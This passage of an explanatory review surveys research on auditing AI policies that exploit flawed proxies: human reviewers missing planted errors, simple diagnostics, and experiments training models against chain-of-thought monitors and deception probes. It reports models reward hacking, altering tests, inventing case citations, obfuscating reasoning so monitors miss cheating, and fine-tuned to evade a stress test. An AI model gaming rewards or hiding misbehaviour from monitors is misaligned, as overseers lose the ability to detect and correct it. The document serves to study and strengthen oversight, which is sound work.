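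Other medical studies had similar results. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not undo the harm from a misleading answer. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding a visual explanation raised it only to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations made clinicians trust the AI more without making them significantly more accurate than the AI's advice alone did, an effect that would leave an auditor worse off.

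### Finding planted faults

The most direct evidence comes from studies in which researchers plant errors and count how many of them people find. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted false statements into a paper describing research by an AI system and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had the paper and the code. The other four also had the system's full research records and an AI assistant that could search them.

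| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The four reviewers without the assistant found one planted error between them, even though they had the code. Some of the other problems they reported may have been real faults that nobody had planted. With only four people in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The study also cannot separate the effect of the assistant from that of the records.

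A companion experiment without human reviewers suggests that access to the records matters a great deal. An AI auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, looked for 25 false claims among 50. Queen and colleagues scored it from 0 to 1, combining the share of false claims it caught with the share of its accusations that were correct. It scored 0.97 with the records and 0.27 with only the report. How the records were organised also mattered. When the auditors worked from another system's records, three out of six missed an inflated figure because the summary only pointed to the file containing the true one. In a third system's records, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the researchers had used the same data for selection and final evaluation. The evidence was in the records but scattered across separate experiments.

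People also miss errors in simple scores. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos and then review an AI judge's ratings of them. The researchers had altered some of the AI's ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of the altered ratings were suitable for analysis. Participants knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

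Participants objected to 44 per cent of the planted errors and to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of the two-point errors and 55 per cent of the four-point ones. If one rating in ten were wrong and these rates held, about two-thirds of the objections would be to correct ratings. However, rating the videos beforehand may have protected participants from the errors they missed. They left their own rating unchanged in 79 per cent of the cases where they saw a planted error.

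In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They were often very confident when they missed these defects. Some ran only generic checks or produced no evidence that could have exposed the defect, while others saw such evidence and misread it.

Experts can also spend their time badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants asked to oversee an AI grader started grading every test themselves. They realised they could not finish, and suggested concentrating on tests with zero marks, full marks or unusual answers.

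The form of assistance can help people with some faults but not others. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people who reported illegal online content with advice from an AI that sometimes made planted errors. These errors reduced people's accuracy less with "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against possible answers, than with conventional explanations. But when the advice was too sweeping, people recommended just as many excessive removals with either approach.

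### From crowd workers to professional auditors

Crowd workers do short tasks for a few dollars and have little to lose if they miss an error. Students are also common in this research. The 71 auditors in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) were students, most of whom had never tested AI systems for faults. They had 12 minutes for each version of the task. Professional auditors have more training and time, and their reputations depend on the result.

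Expertise makes people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but it does not fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80 to 20 per cent and that of very experienced readers from 82 to 46 per cent. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. A policy that behaves well whenever auditors are likely to look could build trust in the same way.

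Professionals can also miss a fault that no single case reveals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They found that participants followed the advice 55 per cent of the time, whether or not the AI was biased. Discrimination usually shows up as a pattern across many decisions, so a simple count of approvals by group may reveal discrimination that reviewers miss even when they examine each application carefully.

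Human review can still improve results. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), an AI's shortlists of job candidates scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, while the candidates recruiters chose from its recommendations scored 0.791. Candidates whom recruiters found by hand scored 0.813, and combining the AI's recommendations with a search by hand gave the fairest results.

The size of an effect among crowd workers is therefore a poor guide to how auditors would perform, but auditors probably share their main weaknesses, because trained professionals also follow bad advice and overlook errors. Auditors have the advantage of expecting to find faults, but this may not be enough without the right evidence, since the reviewers who had only the paper and the code were also looking for errors.

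## Experiments: simple diagnostics tried on policies known to exploit a proxy

An auditor of a real system rarely knows in advance whether a policy exploits its proxy, so when a check finds nothing, the auditor cannot tell whether the check missed something. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a policy that raises its score on a flawed proxy, confirming that it does the real job badly, and seeing which checks expose it.

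### A check that overlapped with the proxy

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write like a lawyer. The reward for each response was

1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

Each feature was measured in standard deviations from the model's original average, capped at three. The model had to answer yes-or-no legal questions and end with the line "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward did not depend on whether the answer was right or even present.

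Training cut accuracy on 320 test questions from 0.500, no better than guessing, to 0.072. Accuracy fell because most answers were missing: the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 0.900 to 0.109. The trained model gave only 35 answers, and 23 were right. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but the reward kept increasing with length past that limit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, which often left no room for the answer line. The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer. Sahoo and Shenk could not separate the two explanations, and suggest repeating the test with a higher limit.

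They calculated four diagnostics, none of which affected training. The Confidence Theater Score measures how much a response looks like a lawyer's work, from 0 to 1. For a response with c citations, j legal terms and w words, and with the averages from this experiment filled in, it is

1/(1 + e^(−z/10.8)), where z = 0.40(c − 0.25) + 0.35(j − 0.29) + 0.25(w − 10.8)

The average score rose from 0.836 to 0.982. After training, almost every response scored about 0.99 and almost none contained a correct answer, so the score no longer indicated which responses were good.

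The formula shows that the score is almost entirely a measure of length, which training rewarded. A typical response from the original model has 108 words and scores 0.90. Ten more citations would raise the score to 0.93, but 86 more words, the average increase during training, would raise it to 0.99. An advantage of a simple check is that anyone can discover this by putting a few numbers into the formula, but that helps only if someone does so before relying on the check.

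An auditor who took a high score as a sign of expertise would have approved the trained model. One who took it as a warning would have flagged the model, but would also have flagged any long and careful answer, and could have learned as much from the proxy.

Keeping a check out of training therefore does not protect it if it overlaps with the proxy. In this simple case of spillover, the proxy made responses longer, which raised the score just as if it had been part of the reward. The clinic's share of patients waiting more than 14 days has the same weakness. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy. An auditor can test for overlap before training by changing one rewarded feature, such as by padding some responses with empty sentences, and seeing whether the score changes. The experiment used one model and one training run, so the size of the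 collapse may not carry over to other models, but the arithmetic behind the overlap does not depend on the run.

### The right form with the wrong substance

A check can cover features outside the proxy and still measure only appearances. Sahoo and Shenk's Citation Plausibility Rate is the share of a response's citations that have a believable form. A full reference counts as plausible if it has a known series of law reports, a volume number up to 600 and a year between 1789 and 2025. A case name needs only three or more letters on each side of the "v."

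The software found 12 case names in the trained model's responses to a separate set of 84 questions, and all 12 passed. The model's average rate was only 0.107 because responses without citations counted as zero, not because most of the citations failed. The name "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a real US Supreme Court decision. Some of the others may be real cases whose names the software had shortened, but only a search of a case database could show which ones are. Such a search would also be a simple check that a policy could not pass by inventing cases, though it could still pass by citing real cases irrelevant to the question.

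*When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* found a similar problem with prices in a simulated hotel. Its editors revised a table of room prices to make a policy behave more like a benchmark policy, without seeing the revenue. The main diagnostic compares how often each policy charges each price:

distance = sum over all prices of |policy's share − benchmark's share|

A distance of 0 means the two policies charge the same mix of prices, and 2 means they have no prices in common. The study calculated this distance for all bookings together, within each simulated booking period, and for the situations the benchmark policy encountered.

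| Policy | Revenue per available room ($) | Distance, all bookings | Distance, within each period | Distance, benchmark's situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (one fixed price) | 102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Mechanical conversion of the diagnostic report | 107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Language-model editor | 108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |
| Tree search | 98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
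| Search guided by the report | 99.70 | 0.074 | 0.746 | 0.422 |
| Random search | 93.90 | 0.090 | 0.883 | 0.680 |
| Benchmark | 108.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three search methods moved closer to the benchmark on every distance but earned less than the starting policy. The language-model editor nearly matched the benchmark's revenue, although it moved slightly further from the benchmark in the benchmark's own situations. An auditor who relied on that distance, shown in the last column, would have rejected the most profitable revision and preferred one that earned less than the starting policy.

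A policy can charge the right mix of prices at the wrong times. If the benchmark charges $100 on quiet nights and $180 on busy ones, a policy that does the opposite may still have a distance of 0 from the benchmark over all bookings. Comparing prices in the situations the benchmark encounters would catch this reversal. But a policy's early prices determine how many rooms it has left, so it may soon face situations the benchmark rarely encounters, and the comparison is then a poor guide to how the policy will perform.

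The editors chose among candidate policies largely by the distance over all bookings, so selection could exploit it. Selection did not use the other two distances, but they also compare shares of prices and improved along with the first in all three searches. The distance within each period was the most useful. It ranked the five revised policies in the same order as their revenue, but it rated the starting policy worst, although three of the revisions earned less. These results come from one simulator and a single run of the language-model editor.

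The study also gave the language model scrambled reports, which attached each pricing error to the wrong part of the table. The selected policy had a distance of 0.294 over all bookings, almost as good as the 0.266 achieved with accurate reports, but its revenue fell to $94.30. This run considered 200 candidates rather than 2,500, so the smaller search may explain part of the difference. An auditor can scramble information in the same way to test whether a good score depends on the information that is supposed to produce it.

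### Comparing the proxy with the truth

The most direct diagnostic is to compare the proxy with ground truth, meaning correct answers or measured outcomes. Sahoo and Shenk's Goodhart Divergence Metric is the correlation between the proxy and correctness over recent responses, where a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. They expected a value near 1 for a healthy reward. The value was −0.02 at the end of training, but it had also been around zero during training. The metric showed that the proxy had little to do with correctness, but because this was true from the start, it could not show when the exploitation began.

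Their Regret Gap compares the gains since the start of training:

Regret Gap = gain in proxy − α × gain in correctness

The constant α converts one scale into the other. The gap rose during training and ended at about 1.1, which was a valid warning. Its size is harder to interpret because Sahoo and Shenk estimated α from the first tenth of training, assuming that the proxy and correctness would rise together in that period. In their checkpoints between steps 15 and 45 of 476, however, the proxy rose while accuracy on the 84 separate questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333.

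The correctness score also hid most of the damage. A model that guesses and a model that never answers both average zero, so the score on the 320 test questions fell only from 0.10 to about 0.035. Counting the responses that contained an answer would have been much simpler and clearer. That count fell from 288 to 35, and an auditor can make it without knowing any of the correct answers. It would be very easy to game if it became part of the reward, because a model could start every response with "Answer: Yes".

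More elaborate systems also get much of their detection power from ground truth. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) reports results for one such system on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from games, simulated robots and other environments. The system had a precision of 78.4 per cent (the share of flagged episodes that were exploitation) and a recall of 81.7 per cent (the share of exploiting episodes that it flagged). About 21 per cent of the episodes were exploitation, so the system caught about 375 out of 459, with about 100 false alarms.

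The paper credits these figures to the Evaluator Stress Test, which makes controlled changes to see whether a high score stays high, but the paper's appendices describe a combination of six detectors, none of which makes such changes. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported identical figures for the six detectors, without a stress test. The figures are therefore not evidence that the stress test works.

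Removing the six detectors one at a time helps to show which information matters. Two of them compare the proxy with the true reward, one through their ratio and the other through their correlation. Removing either lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.800 to about 0.76. The other four look for such things as unusual actions or impossible scores, and removing any one of them lowered F1 by at most 0.013. Some complexity was worthwhile here, because a plain threshold on the ratio scored only 0.514.

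A diagnostic can measure the true goal and still be too coarse. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (August 2026), a very small language model played Wordle, a game in which a player has six attempts to guess a hidden word. After each guess, green tiles mark correct letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark correct letters in the wrong place. The flawed proxy gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones.

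One policy that exploited the proxy spent its early turns collecting yellow tiles and then solved the puzzle. It won 64.5 per cent of its games, compared with 53.0 per cent for the model it started from, so an auditor who looked only at wins would have promoted it. But its score on a metric that gives more credit for faster wins fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

A similar finding about another policy had to be withdrawn. At first its true score appeared to be 0.051 below the original model's, but the two had been tested on different hidden words. When the training was repeated twice and the resulting policies were tested on the same words as the original model, the differences were −0.002 and +0.002. Using the same cases for every policy is an easy way to avoid such mistakes.

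### Changing what should not matter

When measuring the truth is impractical, an auditor can change something that should not affect the score and check whether the score changes. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) does this with logic puzzles. A model gets descriptions of trains and has to find a general rule for which ones are eastbound. A weak verifier will accept "train0 is eastbound" because this is true of the example. The auditor renames every object, keeps properties such as colour the same, and tests the answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but an answer that lists the trains by name fails.

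The renamed puzzle is logically identical to the original, so a genuine rule will always pass this test. But passing doesn't prove that a rule is general, because a model could describe each eastbound train by its exact combination of cars, and that description would also pass.

Form cannot be separated from substance as cleanly in text. Akter and colleagues studied language models trained to please an AI judge, which may give high marks for bullet points and headings.

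1. The judge scores a response.
2. Software produces five versions with a different format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and keeps the length within 5 per cent.
3. Software produces five more versions that keep the format but reword the response or extract its main points.
4. Two further language models check that the new versions preserve the original meaning.
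5. The judge scores the new versions. The average fall in score is F for the changes of format and C for the changes of content.
6. The test flags the response if F/(F + C) is above 0.6. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

In one example of exploitation, F was 0.31, and C was −0.12 because rewording raised the score. In a legitimate response, F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, which gives a ratio of 0.35.

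Akter and colleagues describe the ratio as lying between 0 and 1, but in the example of exploitation it is 1.63. If rewording had raised the score by 0.40 instead of 0.12, the denominator would have been negative and the response would have passed. Small changes can also trigger a misleading alarm, since an F of 0.02 and a C of 0.01 give 0.67. An auditor can find these problems on paper because the last step is simple, but the step that depends on two other language models is much harder to verify. The false-alarm rate was 18.3 per cent when changes of format failed the check on meaning, and 6.2 per cent otherwise.

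The main experiment covered four tasks, including summarising and refusing unsafe requests, and people labelled 1,200 cases. The abstract reports a precision of 74.2 per cent and a recall of 78.6 per cent, which match the result for summaries judged by GPT-4. The paper's comparison with other methods gives a precision of 71.7 per cent and a recall of 75.2 per cent across all the cases. These results come from combining the stress test with detectors that track whether the judge still agrees with human raters and whether the model's reasoning is valid. Without the stress test, precision was 68.1 per cent and recall 70.8 per cent, so its contribution was modest.

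The test mainly catches exploits that depend on format. It found 76 per cent of those, but only 14 per cent of confident falsehoods, 12 per cent of cases in which the model flattered the user by agreeing, and 18 per cent of invented citations. Tracking agreement with human raters caught between 67 and 71 per cent of these other exploits, but only 48 per cent of the format exploits. The two checks work well together because they fail on different cases, but tracking agreement needs people to keep rating responses.

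Akter and colleagues also fine-tuned models with a description of the test and instructions to keep exploiting the judge while staying unaffected by the changes. The test still worked, but less well. Precision fell from 74.2 to 65.9 per cent and recall from 78.6 to 68.7 per cent, while false alarms rose from 5.1 to 12.3 per cent. However, these models were not rewarded for passing the test, and a policy trained on its verdicts might evade it more often.

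When the models tried to evade all the detectors at once, with a judge that was harder to fool, precision was 78.1 per cent and recall 74.3 per cent. The paper compares these figures with the original stress-test results, which makes the attack look almost harmless. A fairer comparison is with the same judge and no attack, where recall was 79.1 per cent, so the attack reduced recall by almost five points.

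The test also worked fairly well on new kinds of change, such as reordering sentences or making the tone more formal. With the same threshold, the F1 score fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. An auditor could therefore choose new changes for each audit.

### Telling exploitation from ordinary change

Sometimes an auditor has only the records of an older policy and wants to judge a new one before anyone uses it. The standard method gives each recorded game a weight, which is the probability that the new policy would have made the same moves divided by the probability that the old policy would. Games that the new policy would be likely to play count for more. The effective sample size shows how many of the n records still contribute:

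(sum of weights)²/(n × sum of squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, this is 1. If one game out of 2,000 carries all the weight, it is 0.0005, and any estimate from the records is worthless.

The Wordle study began with the hypothesis that a very low effective sample size might be a sign of exploitation. The table shows it alongside a simpler measure, the share of the new policy's moves that the old policy would make only when exploring at random. The old policy would make each of these moves with a probability of about one in a thousand.

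| New policy | Effective sample size | Share of rarely logged moves |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, trained with slightly different settings | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the flawed proxy but did not exploit it | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Benign and much better at the game | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Worse on both the proxy and the true score | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Higher proxy, unchanged true score | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Three exploiting policies | 0.00 | 0.15 to 0.16 |

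The effective sample size was close to zero for all three exploiting policies, but it was also very low for the policy that had simply become much better. A low value means the new policy behaves differently from the old one, whether better or worse.

To distinguish exploitation from a mere difference between policies, the author adjusted the randomness of a benign policy until the variance of its weights was close to that of the exploiting policy that won more games. This matched control played better than the old policy, with a true score of 0.347 against 0.256. The author then split the 2,000 recorded games into 20 groups and compared six diagnostics: the effective sample size, the variance and entropy of the weights, the largest weight, the share of weight in the top 1 per cent of games, and the estimated proxy score.

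Three of the six diagnostics separated the two policies perfectly. But this could reflect some other difference between the policies, so the diagnostics also had to meet a stricter condition set in advance. Each one's correlation with the estimated gap between proxy and truth had to be at least 0.15 stronger than its correlation with the variance of the weights. None of the six passed. The effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 when it needed 0.50.

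This evidence is weak. The estimated gap came from the same weights that had made the records almost useless for judging the exploiting policy, so even a good diagnostic might have failed. The comparison also involved only one exploiting policy and one benign control. It gives an auditor no reason to treat any of the six diagnostics as a specific sign of exploitation, but it does not rule out that such a sign could exist.

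The count of rarely logged moves did better. It was at most 0.05 for every benign policy in the table and at least 0.15 for every exploiting one. It is easy to explain, and anyone with the old policy's probabilities can recompute it. But the policy that was merely bad scored 0.12, so the count may indicate unfamiliar behaviour in general. The policy with a higher proxy and an unchanged true score also scored 0.12. The author no longer counts that policy as exploiting, but it would qualify under the wider definition that suits auditors.

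The author did not build the two kinds of policy that could break the pattern, and does not know whether they can exist in this game. One would exploit the proxy with moves that are also plausible under the old policy. The other would play well with moves that the old policy almost never makes. Both are easy to imagine in the clinic. If staff already registered one request in ten late, a policy that registered every request late would choose a familiar action each time, and the count would stay near zero. An honest policy that introduced evening appointments would set off the alarm.

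The study's small scale is another reason for caution. It used a model with half a billion parameters, a list of 156 words, one flawed proxy and a single random seed for the estimates from records. The exploiting policies also learned by imitating a scripted player, after seven attempts to produce exploitation through reinforcement learning had failed. Those attempts failed even after the exploit was made much more profitable and the penalty for moving away from the original model was removed. In one of them, the exploit appeared during training and then vanished. A policy that learns an exploit gradually might behave more like the old policy than a scripted player does, and the count could then miss the exploit.

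### The checks side by side

The table leaves out the renaming test for logic puzzles, which works only where an auditor can construct an exactly equivalent task.

| Check | What the auditor needs | Ground truth needed? | What it missed | Did the optimiser know the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence Theater Score | Responses and average counts | No | Missing answers | No, but training rewarded the same features |
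| Citation Plausibility Rate | Responses and rules for citations | No | Whether the cases exist | No, but training rewarded citations |
| Goodhart Divergence Metric | Proxy scores and marked answers | Yes | When exploitation began | No |
| Regret Gap | Proxy scores and marked answers from the start of training | Yes | Nothing, but its size was unreliable | No |
| Count of responses with an answer | Responses | No | Wrong answers | No |
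| Six combined detectors | Detailed training records | Yes, for two of the six | 18% of exploiting episodes | No |
| Evaluator Stress Test (changes of format and content) | The judge, rewriting software and two more models | Only to set the threshold | 82% to 88% of exploits unrelated to format | Yes, from a description |
| Share of games won | Test games | Yes, but only wins and losses | Slower wins | No |
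| Six diagnostics based on weights | Records with the old policy's probabilities | No | The difference between exploitation and other change | No |
| Count of rarely logged moves | Records with the old policy's probabilities | No | The difference between exploiting and merely bad policies | No |
| Distance from the benchmark's price mix | A benchmark policy and a simulator | No | Lost revenue | Yes, through selection |

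Most entries in the last column are "no", so these experiments are better evidence of what the checks can detect than of how well they would work on policies under pressure to pass them. The count of responses with an answer and the count of rarely logged moves look good partly because no policy was under pressure to pass them.

Within those limits, simple checks were not consistently worse than complex ones. Counting answers exposed the legal model more clearly than any of its four purpose-built diagnostics, but the six combined detectors clearly beat a simple ratio. What a check measured mattered more than its complexity. Checks that measured something close to the outcome found the problem, while checks of style or of the overall mix of actions often missed it.

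Ground truth is usually hard to obtain, so an auditor can use simpler checks to decide where to seek it. The Wordle study recommends using the count of rarely logged moves to choose which policies to test directly first. The auditor should still look at some cases that raised no alarm. In Akter and colleagues' experiment with language models, about 17 per cent of the cases were exploitation. At the precision and recall in that experiment, a batch of 1,000 responses would produce about 180 alarms, about 130 of them correct, and about 40 exploits would remain among the 820 responses that raised no alarm. Reading 50 of those 820 at random would give the auditor a better than 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missed exploit.

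## Experiments: training on one diagnostic and watching the others

Most of the policies in those experiments gained nothing by passing the checks. Other researchers have rewarded language-model policies for passing one diagnostic, then measured how well that diagnostic and others left out of training could still detect exploitation. Most of the diagnostics are monitors or probes.

A language-model monitor is a second model that reads the policy's work and scores how suspicious it looks. Some monitors also read the policy's chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write out before answering or acting. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) and estimates whether something such as deception is present. Monitors and probes are not simple checks, because an auditor cannot recompute their outputs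 by hand or say exactly why one failed.

### Penalising what a monitor finds

The best-known of these experiments appears in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which OpenAI published in March 2025. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first used monitors only to observe the model. During training on coding tasks, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time had found two ways to get credit without running all the tests. A monitor built on GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 60 per cent of these exploits when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95 per cent when it also saw the chain of thought.

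The researchers then trained a less advanced model on tasks that made cheating easy to recognise. The model had to make failing tests pass. It was told not to change the tests, but nothing prevented it from doing so. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one once they restored the original tests. They did not use this simple check in training.

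When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more and more. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly every case. The researchers then trained the model again, rewarding it only if the solution passed the tests and the monitor raised no alarm. This version solved more tasks honestly and cheated less overall, but still cheated at a substantial rate. The monitor's recall fell almost to zero, so a developer who had only the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

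OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary for general readers, emphasises that most of the misbehaviour survived. But the penalty helped at first. To compare training with filtering, Baker and colleagues sampled up to 32 solutions to each task and kept the first one that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised model produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised model, without producing more cheating ones. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalised model's accepted solutions, while it stayed low among the unpenalised model's.

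Filtering had a drawback. Midway through training, the model trained without a penalty often produced no acceptable solution in 32 attempts, while the penalised model always produced at least one. MacDermott's argument predicts this pattern, in which discarding failures leaves them visible and training against the check hides them. A developer could have kept the early benefit by stopping training a quarter of the way through, but would have needed the restored tests to know when to stop.

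Baker and colleagues showed the monitor the reasoning but not the changes to the code, so that they could study the chain of thought in isolation. They acknowledge that a monitor would more naturally see everything. In a comment in the 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Josh Levy argues that solving the tasks honestly might have been easier to learn than fooling a monitor that saw both. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against penalties based on part of a policy's behaviour than against all penalties.

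### Penalties that led to honest policies

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) used a probe for deception instead of a monitor. Its coding task rewarded a model for passing tests, which the model could do by writing the expected results into its code instead of solving the problem. The paper describes three possible outcomes of penalising the model when the probe fires. The model may stay honest, it may write deceptive text while its activations change so that the probe no longer fires, or it may write deceptive text that the probe would pass even without that change.

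Researchers can distinguish the last two outcomes by giving the trained model's text to the original model. If the probe fires on the original model's activations but not on the trained model's, the activations have changed. If it fires on neither, the change in the text explains the result.

The activations changed during reinforcement learning with or without the penalty, so a probe could stop working even if the developer left it out of training. The penalty encouraged only changes in the text. Taufeeque and colleagues show that theory predicts this for policy-gradient methods, the usual way of making well-rewarded outputs more likely.

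Training produced honest policies when the penalty and the KL regularisation were both high enough. KL regularisation adds a further penalty based on the policy's KL divergence from the original model. Plausibly, a large penalty outweighs the reward for cheating, while regularisation keeps the policy too close to the original model to find deceptive text that the probe fails to detect. Either setting can also prevent the model from learning the task.

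In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that ordinary penalties were enough to change the activations. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on coding problems with a similar loophole, and ran each experiment ten times. At first, the probe missed exploits because the text had changed. The activations changed too, but only after exploitation had become common, and this lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The studies may disagree about the penalty's effect because they used different tasks and probes.

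Most runs with a penalty from a real probe or monitor still ended in exploitation. Wong and colleagues also simulated less accurate monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time suppressed exploitation at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

The simulated monitor was right 90 per cent of the time and its errors were random, so every kind of exploit earned 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earned about 1.25, even though only about 35 per cent of honest attempts succeeded. A real monitor, however, tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer. If it always misses one kind of exploit, that kind earns the full reward of 3.5 every time, and training makes it more common.

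Accuracy on old examples is therefore a poor guide to how a check will perform once it is part of training, even though it is the usual argument for a richer check. However, more capable monitors lost less accuracy during training than less capable ones. Letting the monitor reason before giving its verdict improved its final accuracy with one model and reduced it with another.

Wong and colleagues also built a probe from the outputs of three earlier runs on the same task. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, exploitation never took hold and the activations did not shift. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data, the penalty again suppressed exploitation, but the activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score by 0.32. A low rate of exploitation was therefore not evidence that the probe still worked.

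A developer may be able to replace a probe that training has damaged. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested this at Goodfire, an interpretability company, using the company's own training method. When training adjusted the activations directly to lower the probe's score, the original probe became much less reliable, even where exploitation had fallen. A new probe fitted to the trained model restored detection. The original probe remained largely reliable when training used the score only as a reward.

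Refitted probes recovered the information in most of the settings tested, including models with up to 32 billion parameters. This agrees with *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which found that new detectors could still pick up dishonesty. However, fitting a new probe requires fresh examples correctly labelled as honest or exploitative. An auditor who could label them reliably would already have another working check, although a probe might make it possible to check far more cases.

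### Leaving the reasoning out of the reward

A developer who wants to keep the chain of thought as a held-out diagnostic could penalise only the model's final output. Jacob Drori, Luke Marks and colleagues tested this precaution in work for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 and found that it was not enough.

The researchers built three tasks in which they expected the model to need the behaviour they penalised in its output. If the model still succeeded at a task but its reasoning no longer mentioned that behaviour, the reasoning had become less informative. The results are averages over ten runs.

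| Task | What the penalty looked for in the output | Effect on the reasoning | Result with both mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer that the model could find reliably only in the program that checked it | References to the checking program | Fewer references, although answers were nearly always correct | Spillover gone, reward still high |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | The derivative written out in full | The written-out derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, with the same reward |
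| Answer a question using a hint that gave the answer | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions, although the model still used the hint | Mentions about as common as without a penalty, but reward close to zero |

The first task used Qwen3-8B, and the penalty had much the same effect whether it was based on a search for a single word or on a language model's judgement. The second used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and is harder to interpret. Its prompt included examples of another method, the product rule, that doesn't require writing out the derivative. The model did not use this method before training, but it could in principle have learned it. The missing derivative would then reflect a real change in how the model solved the problem. The third task used Qwen3-4B. The correct answers in the third task were random, so the model could not have known them without the hint.

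Drori and colleagues identify two causes. First, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so training that changes one can change the other. Second, the reasoning comes before the output and influences it, so when an output avoids the penalty, training reinforces that reasoning, including its omissions.

Their remedy for the first cause is to use one model for the reasoning and another for the output, an arrangement they call mind and face. For the second, they change how training applies the penalty. In simplified form, an ordinary update is

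(task reward − penalty) × (change to the reasoning + change to the output)

Their alternative, reward targeting, removes the penalty's effect on the reasoning:

task reward × (change to the reasoning + change to the output) − penalty × change to the output

Each remedy addresses only one cause, so the researchers also tried them together. The combination worked well on the first two tasks. On the third, it preserved the information but eliminated nearly all the reward, and each remedy on its own also reduced the reward.

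The models in these experiments stopped writing down things they did not need to write down. Earlier work found that reasoning stayed informative when a model had to write it out to complete a task, and Drori and colleagues say their results do not contradict this. The experiments show spillover from the output to the reasoning, but they do not show that a model could carry out a long plan without any trace in its reasoning. Developers can also accidentally expose the reasoning directly to training, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes.

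### Evaded and degraded checks

If spillover can pass from outputs to reasoning, it might also pass between diagnostics as different as a monitor and a probe. Aether Research, an AI safety group, tested this in July 2026. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems and rewarded it for passing one public test, which it could do without solving the problem. In most runs they subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to one diagnostic's suspicion score for the answer, then measured what happened to that diagnostic and the others.

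Before training, the weaker monitor, Anthropic's Haiku 3, had an AUROC of 0.90, and the stronger one, DeepSeek-chat, had an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen exploit a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Each monitor had one version that received only the output and another that also received the reasoning.

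One of the two probes was built from honest and exploitative solutions to the same problems, and the other from different material. Both read the activations of the original model as it processed text the trained model had written. Any loss of accuracy therefore came from changes in the text, not from changes in the trained model's activations.

A check can fail in two ways. It is evaded if exploits get lower suspicion scores than before, so that a threshold set before training misses them. It is degraded if it has become worse at telling exploits from honest answers. The researchers measured the second with d′ ("d-prime"):

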